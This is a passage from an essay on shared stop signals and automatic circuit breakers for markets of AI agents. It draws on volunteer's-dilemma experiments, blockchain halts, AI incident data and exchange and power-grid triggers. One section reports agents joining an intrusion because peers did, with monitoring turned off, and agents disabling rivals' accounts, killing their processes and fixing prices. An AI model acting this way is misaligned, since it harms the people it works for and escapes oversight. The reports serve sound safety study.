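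Mount Ontake in Japan erupted with little warning in 2014 and killed 63 people. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) tested in hindsight how a forecasting model would have performed there. The model would have raised 40 false alarms but prevented about 90% of the losses if people had left the mountain each time. The alarms would have been worthwhile because closing hiking trails costs little. The result rests on a single eruption, and Ardid and colleagues note that the people who bear the cost of closures, such as tour operators, are often not the ones a warning saves.

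The same test gives different results for a market. With 99 harmless disturbances for every cascade, ten operators under the one-call rule would stop falsely between nine and ten times for each real cascade. At $2.8 million a halt, those false alarms would cost about $27 million, which is less than the $100 million loss the signal would avoid. At $19 million a halt, they would cost $180 million, and the group would be better off without the signal. Requiring two calls would cut that $180 million to about $8 million, not counting losses from the slower stop.

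This calculation assumes that people respond to the tenth alarm as they did to the first. *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness* tested that assumption in wild magpies by playing them recorded alarm calls. With no snake present, the birds spent 59% of their time on the lookout after the first call but only 9% after the eighth. With a snake present, the figure fell only from 72% to 56%. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a similar problem in workplaces, where designers set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation to avoid missing anything, and staff then trust the alarms less and react more slowly.

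Other findings suggest that people may keep heeding warnings despite false alarms. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers obeyed collision warnings about equally often at different false alarm rates. Ardid and colleagues report that people continue to evacuate for tsunami warnings even though many prove false, and suggest that trust in the institution and clear communication matter more than the number of alarms.

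Britain's railways have a shared stop signal, the Railway Emergency Call, which tells all trains in the vicinity to stop (RSSB, *GSM-R Failure*). The same radio has a yellow button for urgent matters that don't require trains to stop. Network Rail's *GSM-R Bulletin* (2016) complained that people were pressing the yellow button for routine requests, such as permission to depart, and warned that overuse could lessen the impact of a genuine emergency. The warning was about the yellow button rather than the stop signal, and Network Rail gave no measurement of the effect.

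A marketplace that enforces its stop has some protection against members ignoring the signal after repeated false alarms, because the market is closed to everyone. A notice that merely asks agents to stop lacks this protection. False alarms would still damage the marketplace's stop, but more slowly, as members might move their trade elsewhere, vote for a higher threshold, or prepare other ways to place orders during a pause.

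### Which mistake is more likely?

The curse is strongest where nothing else discourages people from acting alone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that laws, negotiations and other institutions usually limit it, and that it matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Trade between AI agents is new and few rules yet govern it, but the first-halter cost strongly discourages operators from stopping alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that where a group is already biased against acting alone, their advice to hold back would make matters worse. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that punishment, loyalty and ordinary conformity already suppress too much useful action.

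People show both tendencies in experiments. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports that people usually act alone too readily, but that fear of sole responsibility restrains them when only a few can act and the stakes are high.

Whether operators stop too often or too late depends mainly on who is harmed by a halt and how many firms can call one. In a market of five to ten firms, where the caller faces lawsuits and everyone else loses half an hour of trade, halts will probably come too late. With a hundred firms and a pause that disrupts deliveries or payments for all of them, a rule that lets any single firm halt everyone would probably produce too many halts.

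Measures against free-riding can lead operators to stop too often instead of too late. If legal protection cut the caller's cost from $1 million to $100,000, the caller would halt at a 1% chance of a cascade. The group should wait for 1.9% if a halt costs each of the others $200,000, and for 18% if it costs them $2 million, so the caller would act too soon in both cases. Splitting the whole cost of every halt equally among the ten operators would give each the same threshold as the group, and nobody would save money by waiting for a rival to call. Honest mistakes would still add up, however, because any one of the ten could close the market by misreading its own data.

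## What have people and AI agents done when any of them could stop?

In laboratory experiments, each person is less likely to act in a larger group, as the volunteer's dilemma predicts, but somebody usually acts anyway. Outside the laboratory, people often don't use a stop that is within reach, and free-riding is seldom the main reason. Competing firms that run blockchains have stopped a shared network together, though it took them hours. The evidence on AI agents is indirect. Researchers have watched agents fight, collude and overload a shared system, but none of the experiments described here gave rival agents a shared stop signal that left the sender worse off for using it.

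### One decision, with no time to confer

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested the theory on groups of 2 to 12 people over 20 rounds in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each player earned 1 unit if anybody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2. The cost was therefore a quarter of the 0.8 units a volunteer could save, compared with a tenth in the running example of ten operators.

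| Group size | Each volunteers, in theory | Each volunteers, estimated from the data | Nobody volunteers, in theory | Nobody volunteers, at the estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

The estimates come from *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, a textbook chapter that fits a statistical model to the experiment's data. The last column is calculated from those estimates, assuming players choose independently. Goeree and colleagues report the same pattern in the raw results, where individuals volunteered less in larger groups but rounds without any volunteer became rarer. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* notes that experiments typically support the first prediction but not the second.

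In the statistical model, people usually pick the better option but make mistakes, especially when the two options are almost equally good. These mistakes move everyone's rate of volunteering towards 50%. In a group of twelve, the rate rises from 12% to 20%, and the extra volunteers cut the chance of failure by two thirds. AI operators could not safely rely on such mistakes, because a firm that sends the decision to its lawyers may make fewer of them, and the same carelessness would also cause false alarms.

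In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested much larger groups. In Amsterdam and Valencia, 648 people each decided once whether to volunteer, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8.

| Group size | Volunteered at a cost of €5 | Volunteered at a cost of €8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 20% |
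| 15 | 20% | 11% |
| 39 | 23% | 23% |
| About 100 | 21% | 18% |

Theory predicts that fewer than 1% of people in a group of 100 will volunteer, but about a fifth did. All 16 groups of 15 or more people had at least one volunteer. Groups of three had one only 67% of the time when volunteering cost less, and 41% when it cost more. Only four of the 16 larger groups had more than 15 members, so there is little data on the largest groups.

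These groups succeeded, but with a lot of duplicated effort. In the group of 103, about 22 people paid €5 each when one payment would have been enough. The group still earned 90% of its maximum possible earnings, because €5 is small compared with €10 for each of 103 people. If every operator that called a halt had to pay damages, the duplication would matter more.

The higher cost made a noticeable difference only in groups of three. A €3 difference in a laboratory is a poor guide to what a company will do when it faces a lawsuit, so this result is only weak evidence that reducing the cost of halting first would achieve little in a large market.

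The evidence on threshold rules is weaker still. Kopányi-Peuker describes a 1993 study by Murnighan and colleagues, who asked students about imaginary situations that required several volunteers. The students were more willing to volunteer when a situation required more volunteers. That fits the better equilibrium under a threshold rule, in which operators expect one another to call, rather than the one in which all stay silent. But volunteering cost the students nothing, since they had no money at stake.

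### Waiting while someone else loses money

*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) reports the laboratory experiment most like a cascade. Eighty people in Copenhagen took part, some as victims and the rest as bystanders. A victim began each round with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander helped. Each bystander had 24 points, and the first to help lost 4 points. In the first seven rounds, bystanders chose in advance how many seconds they would wait.

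| | One bystander | Two bystanders | Four bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders who chose to help at once | 61% | 18% | 11% |
| Bystanders who chose never to help | 25% | 29% | 35% |
| Average wait that bystanders chose | 5.6 seconds | 9.5 seconds | 11.0 seconds |
| Average time until the victim got help | 5.6 seconds | 4.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Victims who got help | 75% | 93% | 98% |

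The averages count "never" as 20 seconds. Seven further rounds, played live against a clock, gave similar results, and 79%, 88% and 92% of victims got help. The differences in how quickly help came could be due to chance, but victims were clearly more likely to get help from a group than from one person.

This is good evidence of free-riding. Psychologists usually say instead that bystanders hold back because they fear looking foolish if nothing is wrong, take other people's calm as a sign of safety, or feel less responsible in a crowd. The Copenhagen bystanders knew exactly what the victim was losing, which rules out the first two explanations. A weaker sense of responsibility might explain why people chose not to help, but most of those who held back chose to help later, so they were apparently willing to pay but hoped someone else would pay first.

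The victims did better in larger groups because people differ in their willingness to help. Campos-Mercade estimates that about 30% of the bystanders would never help. A victim with one bystander therefore has a 30% chance of meeting such a person, but the chance that all four bystanders in a larger group are like that is less than 1%. The general rule in *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) is that a group is more likely than one person to produce the good outcome when most people would not act if they were alone, and less likely when most would. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* also reports that people gave less when others could give, yet the recipient ended up better off.

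Having many operators would give the same protection only if their reasons for refusing to halt were unrelated. If each of ten firms has an independent 30% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is about six in a million. If all ten use the same standard contract and get the same legal advice, that chance could be close to 30%.

Groups of two or four were also less likely to help immediately, doing so 34% of the time compared with 61% for a lone bystander, though they overtook the lone bystander after about three seconds. If a cascade does most of its damage at the start, one firm with sole responsibility might therefore do better than ten that could all act.

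The bystanders in the experiment did not share the victim's loss, so they helped out of concern for a stranger. Operators in a market would be protecting their own money, which should make them more willing to act, but they would also have to guess what acting might cost.

### Deadlines and repeated encounters

How long people wait seems to depend on whether delay lowers their payoffs. Otsubo and Rapoport (2008), in *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon*, used a game in which everyone's payoff fell steadily until somebody volunteered. According to Kopányi-Peuker, the players, in groups of nine, volunteered earlier than theory predicts and responded to cost in the expected direction.

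In a 2017 experiment by Babcock and colleagues, groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited them all. Any member could invest at any time, and waiting carried no penalty until time ran out. About 84% of groups succeeded, roughly two thirds of them at the very last moment, and in the rest nobody invested.

A cascade that ends in an irreversible payment resembles the second experiment, which suggests that people wait until the last moment to act. If a halt takes time to carry out, starting it at the last moment would be too late.

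Firms that deal with each other every day might learn to share the burden of stopping first. In *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, pairs of players with equal costs mostly took turns volunteering, and when costs differed, the player with the lower cost was more likely to volunteer. Turn-taking is harder for ten firms that might see one cascade in five years than for two players in a laboratory. Everyone at a firm who remembered the arrangement might have left before its turn came again.

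### A button beside the escalator

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, on Boston's transit system. His clothing caught in the steps and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez reports that surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

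Free-riding explains little of this. Pressing the button would have taken almost no effort, so a rider who understood the danger and thought of the button had no reason to leave it to somebody else. Two riders briefly pulled at him before moving on, which took more effort than pressing a button. They may not have realized how serious his situation was, or that they could stop the machine. Such inaction is also unusual. Perez cites a study of surveillance footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

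This suggests that operators' employees need practice with a shared stop signal. An employee who has never used one may instead spend the first minutes of a cascade trying to fix her own firm's agent, much as the two riders tried to pull a man free of a moving escalator.

Pilots seldom stop a bad landing approach, even though they are trained to. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up as it nears the runway, airline rules generally require the crew to *go around*, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away for another attempt. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) found that crews did so in only about 3% of these unstable approaches.

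A crew cannot free-ride on others here, because only it can abandon its own landing, and its pilots would be in the crash. At most, each of the two pilots might leave the decision to the other. The foundation gave more weight to pilots' view that the criteria were unrealistic and to managers who did little when crews ignored them. Most unstable approaches also end in a normal landing, so pilots come to see carrying on as safe, while a go-around always uses extra fuel and time.

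An operator deciding alone would face the same temptation. It would weigh the certain loss from halting against a disaster it had never seen, and each time it kept running through a disturbance without harm, the next one would look safer. A rule that only requires operators to halt could therefore fail even if none of them could free-ride.

### Four in five AI incidents had no stop

The broadest evidence on AI systems comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Its May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

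In 972 of these cases, or 80%, nothing interrupted the system while it was doing harm. An apology or a later withdrawal did not count as an interruption. In one case, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez recorded no stop.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
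| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

Of the 972 systems that kept going, Perez found that 340 had a stop available that nobody used. For the other 632, a stop was possible but did not exist, usually because nobody had the legal authority to impose one. Among systems that act over several steps with little supervision, including self-driving cars and software agents, however, a technical means of stopping them was missing in 30 of the 35 cases without a stop. Systems of this kind were also stopped more often, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for systems with no such autonomy.

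The 80% figure doesn't measure the chance that someone will halt a dangerous AI system, because the catalogue over-represents failures: an early stop that prevents harm may never reach the database. Some of the classifications are also uncertain. The two models' classifications of what had stopped a system matched in about 80% of incidents, but those of whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the models matched and changed five. The finding about legal authority depends heavily on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar material as a legal problem.

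The figures also don't measure free-riding. Most of the incidents involve false or harmful information, often from a single system, and few resemble a failure spreading among rival firms. The 340 unused stops are the most relevant, but Perez's questions don't show whether the people who could have acted were waiting for someone else, hadn't noticed the harm or didn't think it was their responsibility.

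### Rivals that stopped a network together

Blockchains provide the clearest examples of competing firms halting a system they share. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent firms and individuals, called *validators*, maintain together while competing for fees and rewards. If enough validators refuse to process new transactions, none go through.

| Network | The theft | What the validators did | Time taken |
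|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Smart Chain, October 2022 | An attacker created tokens worth about $570 million | Stopped the whole network | Halted within hours, restarted about eight hours later |
| Sui, May 2025 | An attacker took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the network | Refused the attacker's transactions, which froze about $160 million | Froze the money within hours while other users carried on |
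| Berachain, November 2025 | A flaw in software from the exchange Balancer put about $12 million at risk | Stopped the whole network | Halted the same day, restarted the next |

In each case, a central organisation helped the validators to act together. BNB Smart Chain had 44 validators in different time zones, 26 of them active. Its core team contacted them one by one, which the team later said had delayed the shutdown. By then the attacker had moved an estimated $100 million or more to other networks, but most of the stolen tokens remained where the attacker could not use them. Sui's validators acted with support from the foundation that promotes the network. A week later, participants with about 90% of the voting power approved a software change to recover the frozen money. Berachain's validators stopped while its core developers prepared a repair, and the person holding the money returned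 it.

The validators did not face several of the obstacles that operators of AI agents face. Everyone could see the theft on a public ledger, so there was little risk of a false alarm. The validators earned their income from a network whose reputation was at stake. Most importantly, a validator that stopped did not lose customers to a rival on the same network, because nobody could trade once enough validators had stopped. Responsibility for the halt was also spread across the group.

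These examples are selected successes, and the Balancer theft shows how much a halt depends on the network. The same flaw cost users far more on Ethereum, which kept running. Ethereum has far more validators, and they are more scattered. It also has no team that could contact them all and a strong tradition of not interfering with transactions. A marketplace for AI agents with a few dozen known members would be more like Berachain, and an open environment would be more like Ethereum.

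The validators took hours to stop, even though the theft was obvious, they had a trusted organiser and they had little reason to free-ride. A similar delay could be too slow for AI agents. In the valve market, the pump makers' agents had ordered 100,000 unnecessary valves after ten minutes.

### AI agents with the power to stop one another

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved hundreds of agents that could see what the others were doing. A month later, Anderson (2026) wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that there was no evidence so far that any of them had tried to report or stop the attack. In their recorded reasoning, some agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue.

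That looks like conformity rather than free-riding, because these agents were pursuing the attack themselves. They were also an unusual sample. Anderson points out that agents probably found the shared message board only if they were already looking for a way to cheat on their tasks, and that OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals and turned off monitoring for the test.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides more controlled evidence. In one experiment, three copies of the same model had orders to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs for each model.

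The agents soon concluded that somebody was sabotaging their work, and retaliated. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' processes. In most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked out the others or the agents never reached a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the rest. In many of the truces, the agents removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in.

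The agents were willing to use a stop, but they used it against competitors. An agent gains by shutting down a competitor, whereas an operator that invokes a shared stop also pauses its own trade and bears the first-halter cost. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the danger of giving agents a stop signal they can aim at one another than about a shared stop. The truces are more encouraging, since every agent had to agree to them. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their orders and let the winner take over the program. But the three agents in each run were copies of one model, trained by a single developer.

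A second experiment came closer to a cascade. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot about 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. It was reasonable for each agent to keep trying, but this made the congestion worse for all of them, as with the purchasing agents in the valve market. The agents had no shared signal to pause everyone, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have used one.

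Agents cooperated quickly when it was profitable. Three to eight agents sold the same product, with the same wholesale cost, and each was instructed to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched each other's prices to the penny without one, by watching a public list. Agents that can collude this easily could presumably also agree on who should call a halt, or that nobody should. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, agents that could talk all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment.

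Recognising a cascade may require agents to combine what they know, since each firm sees only its own logs. Anthropic tested this skill by dividing the facts about a decision among four agents. The facts that all four shared pointed to the wrong choice, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Polling agents before a halt could therefore give the wrong answer even when none of them has a reason to lie.

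Central banks have started to study similar behaviour in financial markets. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said the Bank was working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations of AI traders (Breeden, 2026). The work, called Project Logos, looks at which features of an agent's design lead to herding. It could also explore market-wide kill switches, but Breeden reported no results.

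A direct test would need only small changes to the Copenhagen experiment. Agents for rival firms would trade while losses mounted every second, and the first to stop the market would pay a fixed cost. Researchers could then vary the number of firms, the mix of models and the number of calls required to stop the market, and include disturbances that turn out to be harmless. They would also have to vary the agents' instructions, which in practice the operators write. An agent told only to protect its own firm's profit may wait as long as the theory predicts, while one told to avoid harm to others may halt at the first sign of trouble.

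## Do automatic triggers solve the problem?

An automatic trigger is a rule that halts everyone when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit, so nobody has to decide at the time. In theory it removes most of the reasons for waiting. No operator goes first, so none loses customers to rivals that stay open or takes the blame for a false alarm, and none gains by leaving the job to someone else. A computer can also apply the rule in milliseconds, faster than staff could read an alert. But somebody has to choose the quantity and the limit in advance, without knowing what the next cascade will look like. Stock exchanges and power grids have used such rules for decades, but for AI agents there are only proposals so far, and the figures used here to test them are invented.

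### What US exchanges measure

US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after October 1987, when share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. The current breakers halt trading when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls too far below the previous day's close. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* gives the limits as 7%, 13% and 20%. Every exchange and the futures market stop at once, so sellers can't take their orders elsewhere, as they could when the New York Stock Exchange slowed down alone in 2010. Only the 20% limit applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

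Individual shares have their own limits, called price bands. Exchanges must refuse any trade too far above or below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the lowest asking price stays at the bottom of the band for 15 seconds, or the highest bid stays at the top for that long, trading in that share pauses everywhere for five minutes.

The first version of this rule had no bands. Schapiro told the Senate in May 2010 that exchanges had proposed a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% in five minutes. A single mistaken trade could therefore pause a share. The bands, which replaced that version from 2013, block such trades instead.

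The Chicago Mercantile Exchange uses much shorter pauses for futures. According to *Velocity Logic*, published by the exchange's owner, CME Group, trading pauses for a few seconds when a price moves too far within a set time. The pause often covers a whole group of related contracts. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders. Before reopening, the system calculates the price at which trading would resume. If that price is outside an acceptable range, the pause continues for another interval, up to a maximum number of times.

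| Market | What the exchange measures | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US shares | S&P 500 against the previous close | Down 7% or 13%, before 3:25 pm | 15-minute halt at each level |
| All US shares | S&P 500 against the previous close | Down 20%, at any time of day | Market closes for the day |
| One share | Price against its five-minute average | 5% either way for large companies and many funds, 10% for most others, more for cheap shares | No trades outside the band, then a five-minute pause |
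| S&P 500 futures, overnight | Price move within an hour | 3.5% either way | Two-minute pause |
| Futures, when prices jump | Price move within a much shorter time | Depends on the contract | Pause of a few seconds |

The overnight limit also comes from CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### How a grid cuts off its customers

On a power grid, the measured quantity is frequency. Alternating current completes 50 cycles a second in Britain and 60 in North America, as long as power stations produce as much as customers use. When a large station fails, the remaining generators slow down slightly and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, those generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

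Relays in local substations measure the power grid's frequency and disconnect a block of customers when the frequency falls to a preset limit. If it keeps falling, the relays disconnect more blocks at lower limits. They don't need to exchange messages, because the frequency is almost the same everywhere on the grid.

On 9 August 2019, a gas-fired power station and a large offshore wind farm in Britain lost output within seconds of each other. The grid's frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and Britain's relays cut off about 1.1 million customers, roughly 5% of demand. The frequency was back to normal about five minutes later, and every customer had power again within 45 minutes.

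The owners of the two failed generators each agreed to pay £4.5 million after an investigation by Ofgem, the energy regulator. The companies whose relays had disconnected customers paid nothing for the disconnections. One group of local network companies did pay £1.5 million, but for starting to reconnect customers before the grid operator told it to. In this case an automatic rule worked as its supporters hope, because firms were blamed for causing the trouble or restarting too soon but not for stopping.

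Another automatic rule made the day worse by shutting down dozens of commuter trains when the frequency fell below 49 hertz. Many couldn't restart until a technician arrived, and rail disruption lasted for hours after the power came back.

### The five-second pause

The best-known success of a market trigger is the Chicago futures pause of 6 May 2010. Many traders leave *stop orders*, instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. When a falling price sets off one order, the sale can lower the price enough to set off the next.

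In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), Duffy, then executive chairman of CME Group, described how this happened in the main share-index future. One second before the pause, the price was just under 1,070. Sellers took it down to 1,062, which set off a stop order for 150 contracts. That sale set off others, and at 1,059 the price reached another stop order for 150 contracts, which pushed it down to 1,056. More stop orders would have followed, but this chain of sales had now moved the price 6 points, or about half a percent, which was the limit, so the exchange matched no orders for five seconds. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price was 1,097.

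CME Group (2010) credited the pause with leading to the rally that restored order in the share markets that day. CME Group was praising its own system, but some evidence supports the claim. Procter & Gamble and Accenture, whose shares had no comparable pause on every exchange, kept falling for about two minutes after the futures began to recover. But Duffy's testimony also shows that the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 began to recover at about the same moment as the futures without a pause of its own, perhaps because traders price the fund by looking at the futures.

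The pause did not remove the cause of the fall, because the mutual fund company's program, which had been selling futures since 2:32, kept selling until about 2:51. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2:32 and 2:45, investors taking longer-term positions had sold about 80,000 contracts and bought only about 50,000. After the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers came in.

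*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes halts as the standard remedy for a run on a securities market. A short pause can work well against a run because the shares are still worth buying. When prices are falling because of bad news, there is less mispricing for a pause to correct.

### Limits that were never reached

The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading that afternoon. At the time, its limits were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow fell at most 9.16%. Even a 10% fall at the low, which came at 2:47 pm, would not have halted trading. As Schapiro explained, the 10% limit ceased to apply at 2:30, after which the Dow had to fall 20%. Under the current rules, which use the S&P 500, trading would have halted, because that index was down about 8.6% at its lowest.

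Texas had an even narrower miss on 15 February 2021, when extreme cold was putting power stations out of action. The frequency fell to 59.302 hertz, just above the 59.3 at which relays were set to start cutting off customers, so the relays never acted. It stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes. After nine minutes at that level, generators could have begun to disconnect automatically, and the whole grid might have collapsed. Staff at the grid operator prevented this by ordering local companies to cut off customers by hand.

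A limit can also apply to the wrong quantity. During the Ohio failures of August 2003, power lines overloaded one after another, but the frequency stayed close to normal until the final collapse. Relays that measured frequency therefore did not act during the hour or more when cutting off some customers in Cleveland might have kept the power on for the rest.

### Too many halts at once

On 24 August 2015 the single-share pauses worked as designed, but there were far too many of them. Prices fell sharply at the opening after heavy losses in China. Securities and Exchange Commission staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and had also suffered most in 2010.

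Dealers price a fund from the prices of the shares it holds. That morning many of those shares had not opened or were paused, so dealers offered very low prices or none. The funds fell to the bottom of their bands, paused, reopened with few buyers and fell again. Some briefly lost more than 30%, while the shares they held lost far less. Exchanges later changed the procedure for reopening.

The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip because the S&P 500 fell only 5.3%. But the index was still using Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened. The largest fund tracking the index fell 7.8%. If the rule had measured the fund instead, trading would have stopped across the whole market, and dealers would have had 15 minutes to work out what everything was worth.

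Findings are mixed on whether such pauses spread trouble. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* studied the first US single-share rule and found spillovers from paused shares to related shares that were still trading. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, concluded that a halt may not improve trading in the halted share, but helps stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares when the market is falling. The London result is more encouraging for a shared stop signal, which is meant to protect the firms that the cascade has not yet reached.

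### Four days in China and ten in America

China's market-wide circuit breaker came into force at the start of January 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Prices reached both limits on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January they reached the 5% limit within 15 minutes of the opening, and the 7% limit about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that night. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that the halts had failed to stabilise the market and had delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

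The US rule halted trading on only one day between 1988 and the beginning of 2020, then on four days in March 2020 as the coronavirus spread. Optiver's *5 things you should know about* lists the dates and notes that prices have never reached the second or third limit.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | Down 9.5% |
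| 16 March | 9:30 am, one second after the opening | Down 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | Down 5.2% |

On three of the four days, prices ended lower than they had been when trading stopped, but the pandemic was a good reason for shares to lose value, so the falls don't show that the halts failed. An industry group that reviewed the halts for the exchanges concluded that they had calmed the market and done no harm. But Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market as prices approached the limit and thought that trading would probably have been fine without the halts.

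### Does a limit attract prices?

The Chinese episode is the usual example of the *magnet effect*, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it, and so cause it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this effect and compares the same market with and without a circuit breaker.

In the model, investors adjust their holdings continually as news arrives. A halt makes that impossible, so an investor who expects one wants to hold fewer shares when it begins. Those who have borrowed to buy shares are under the most pressure, because they couldn't sell if prices fell further during the halt. They have to sell to less optimistic investors, who will buy only at a lower price. As the market nears the limit, investors become more eager to sell before the halt, so prices fall further and swing more widely than the news alone would justify.

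Wider swings make the limit easier to reach. If prices move at random and the limit is a distance *d* below the current price, the chance of reaching it within an hour is

2 × (1 − Φ(*d*/*σ*))

where *σ* is the typical size of an hour's movement and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below *x*. Suppose the limit is 1% away and a typical movement is 0.5%. The chance of a halt is then about 5%. If nervous selling doubles the typical movement to 1%, the chance rises to 32%. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, an earlier draft of the paper, had already concluded that a circuit breaker's presence makes prices more likely to reach its limit.

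The published version also tested the model on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As prices approached a limit, they swung more widely, large drops became more likely than large gains, and trading increased, all of which fit the model. But a market gets close to the limit only after a large fall, and falling markets tend to be turbulent even without a circuit breaker, so it is hard to tell how much of the turbulence the limit caused.

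Other researchers have looked for the effect and not found it. Abad and Pascual (2007) studied the Spanish stock exchange, where a share that reaches its limit moves into an auction lasting about five minutes. Traders there did not hurry to trade before a share reached its limit. Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) found no such effect in Japanese share-index futures traded in Osaka, where limits were tight. Traders could also trade a similar contract in Singapore, where limits were looser.

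The attraction probably depends on how long a halt lasts and whether traders can get around it, which would explain why these findings differ. The model's investors sell because a halt would trap them, but a five-minute auction traps nobody for long, and a trader in Osaka had another way out. China's second limit trapped everyone until the next day and was only two percentage points below the first. A shared stop has to be hard to get around, or the cascade will continue elsewhere, so keeping halts short is the safer way to weaken the attraction.

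Another remedy is to measure something other than the price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a model that a halt tied to the size of price swings reduces the problem. Chen similarly recommended setting wider limits in markets that are normally more volatile and looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading.

### Speed limits and waiting times for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes circuit breakers for markets where AI agents trade with one another. The triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and agents creating new tools at an unusual rate.

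The marketplace would respond in stages. It might first charge more for each transaction or limit how many requests the fastest agents can make. It would pause all non-essential activity only in more serious cases. Each halt would lead to an investigation, and full trading would resume only after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

Slowing a few agents for a minute does almost no harm, so the marketplace can set a low threshold for the early stages and a higher one for a full pause. However, Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice.

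Besides staged responses of this kind, Reid and colleagues recommend a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. The delay would give people and other agents more time to respond and would damp the feedback. How well it works depends on the agents' instructions.

Suppose every order in the valve market waits an hour before it reaches the supplier. If each purchasing agent counts its waiting orders as valves on order, it orders 2,000 extra valves and then has no reason to order more until the quote changes an hour later. Ordering the 100,000 unnecessary valves now takes ten hours instead of ten minutes, and operators can cancel each batch while it waits.

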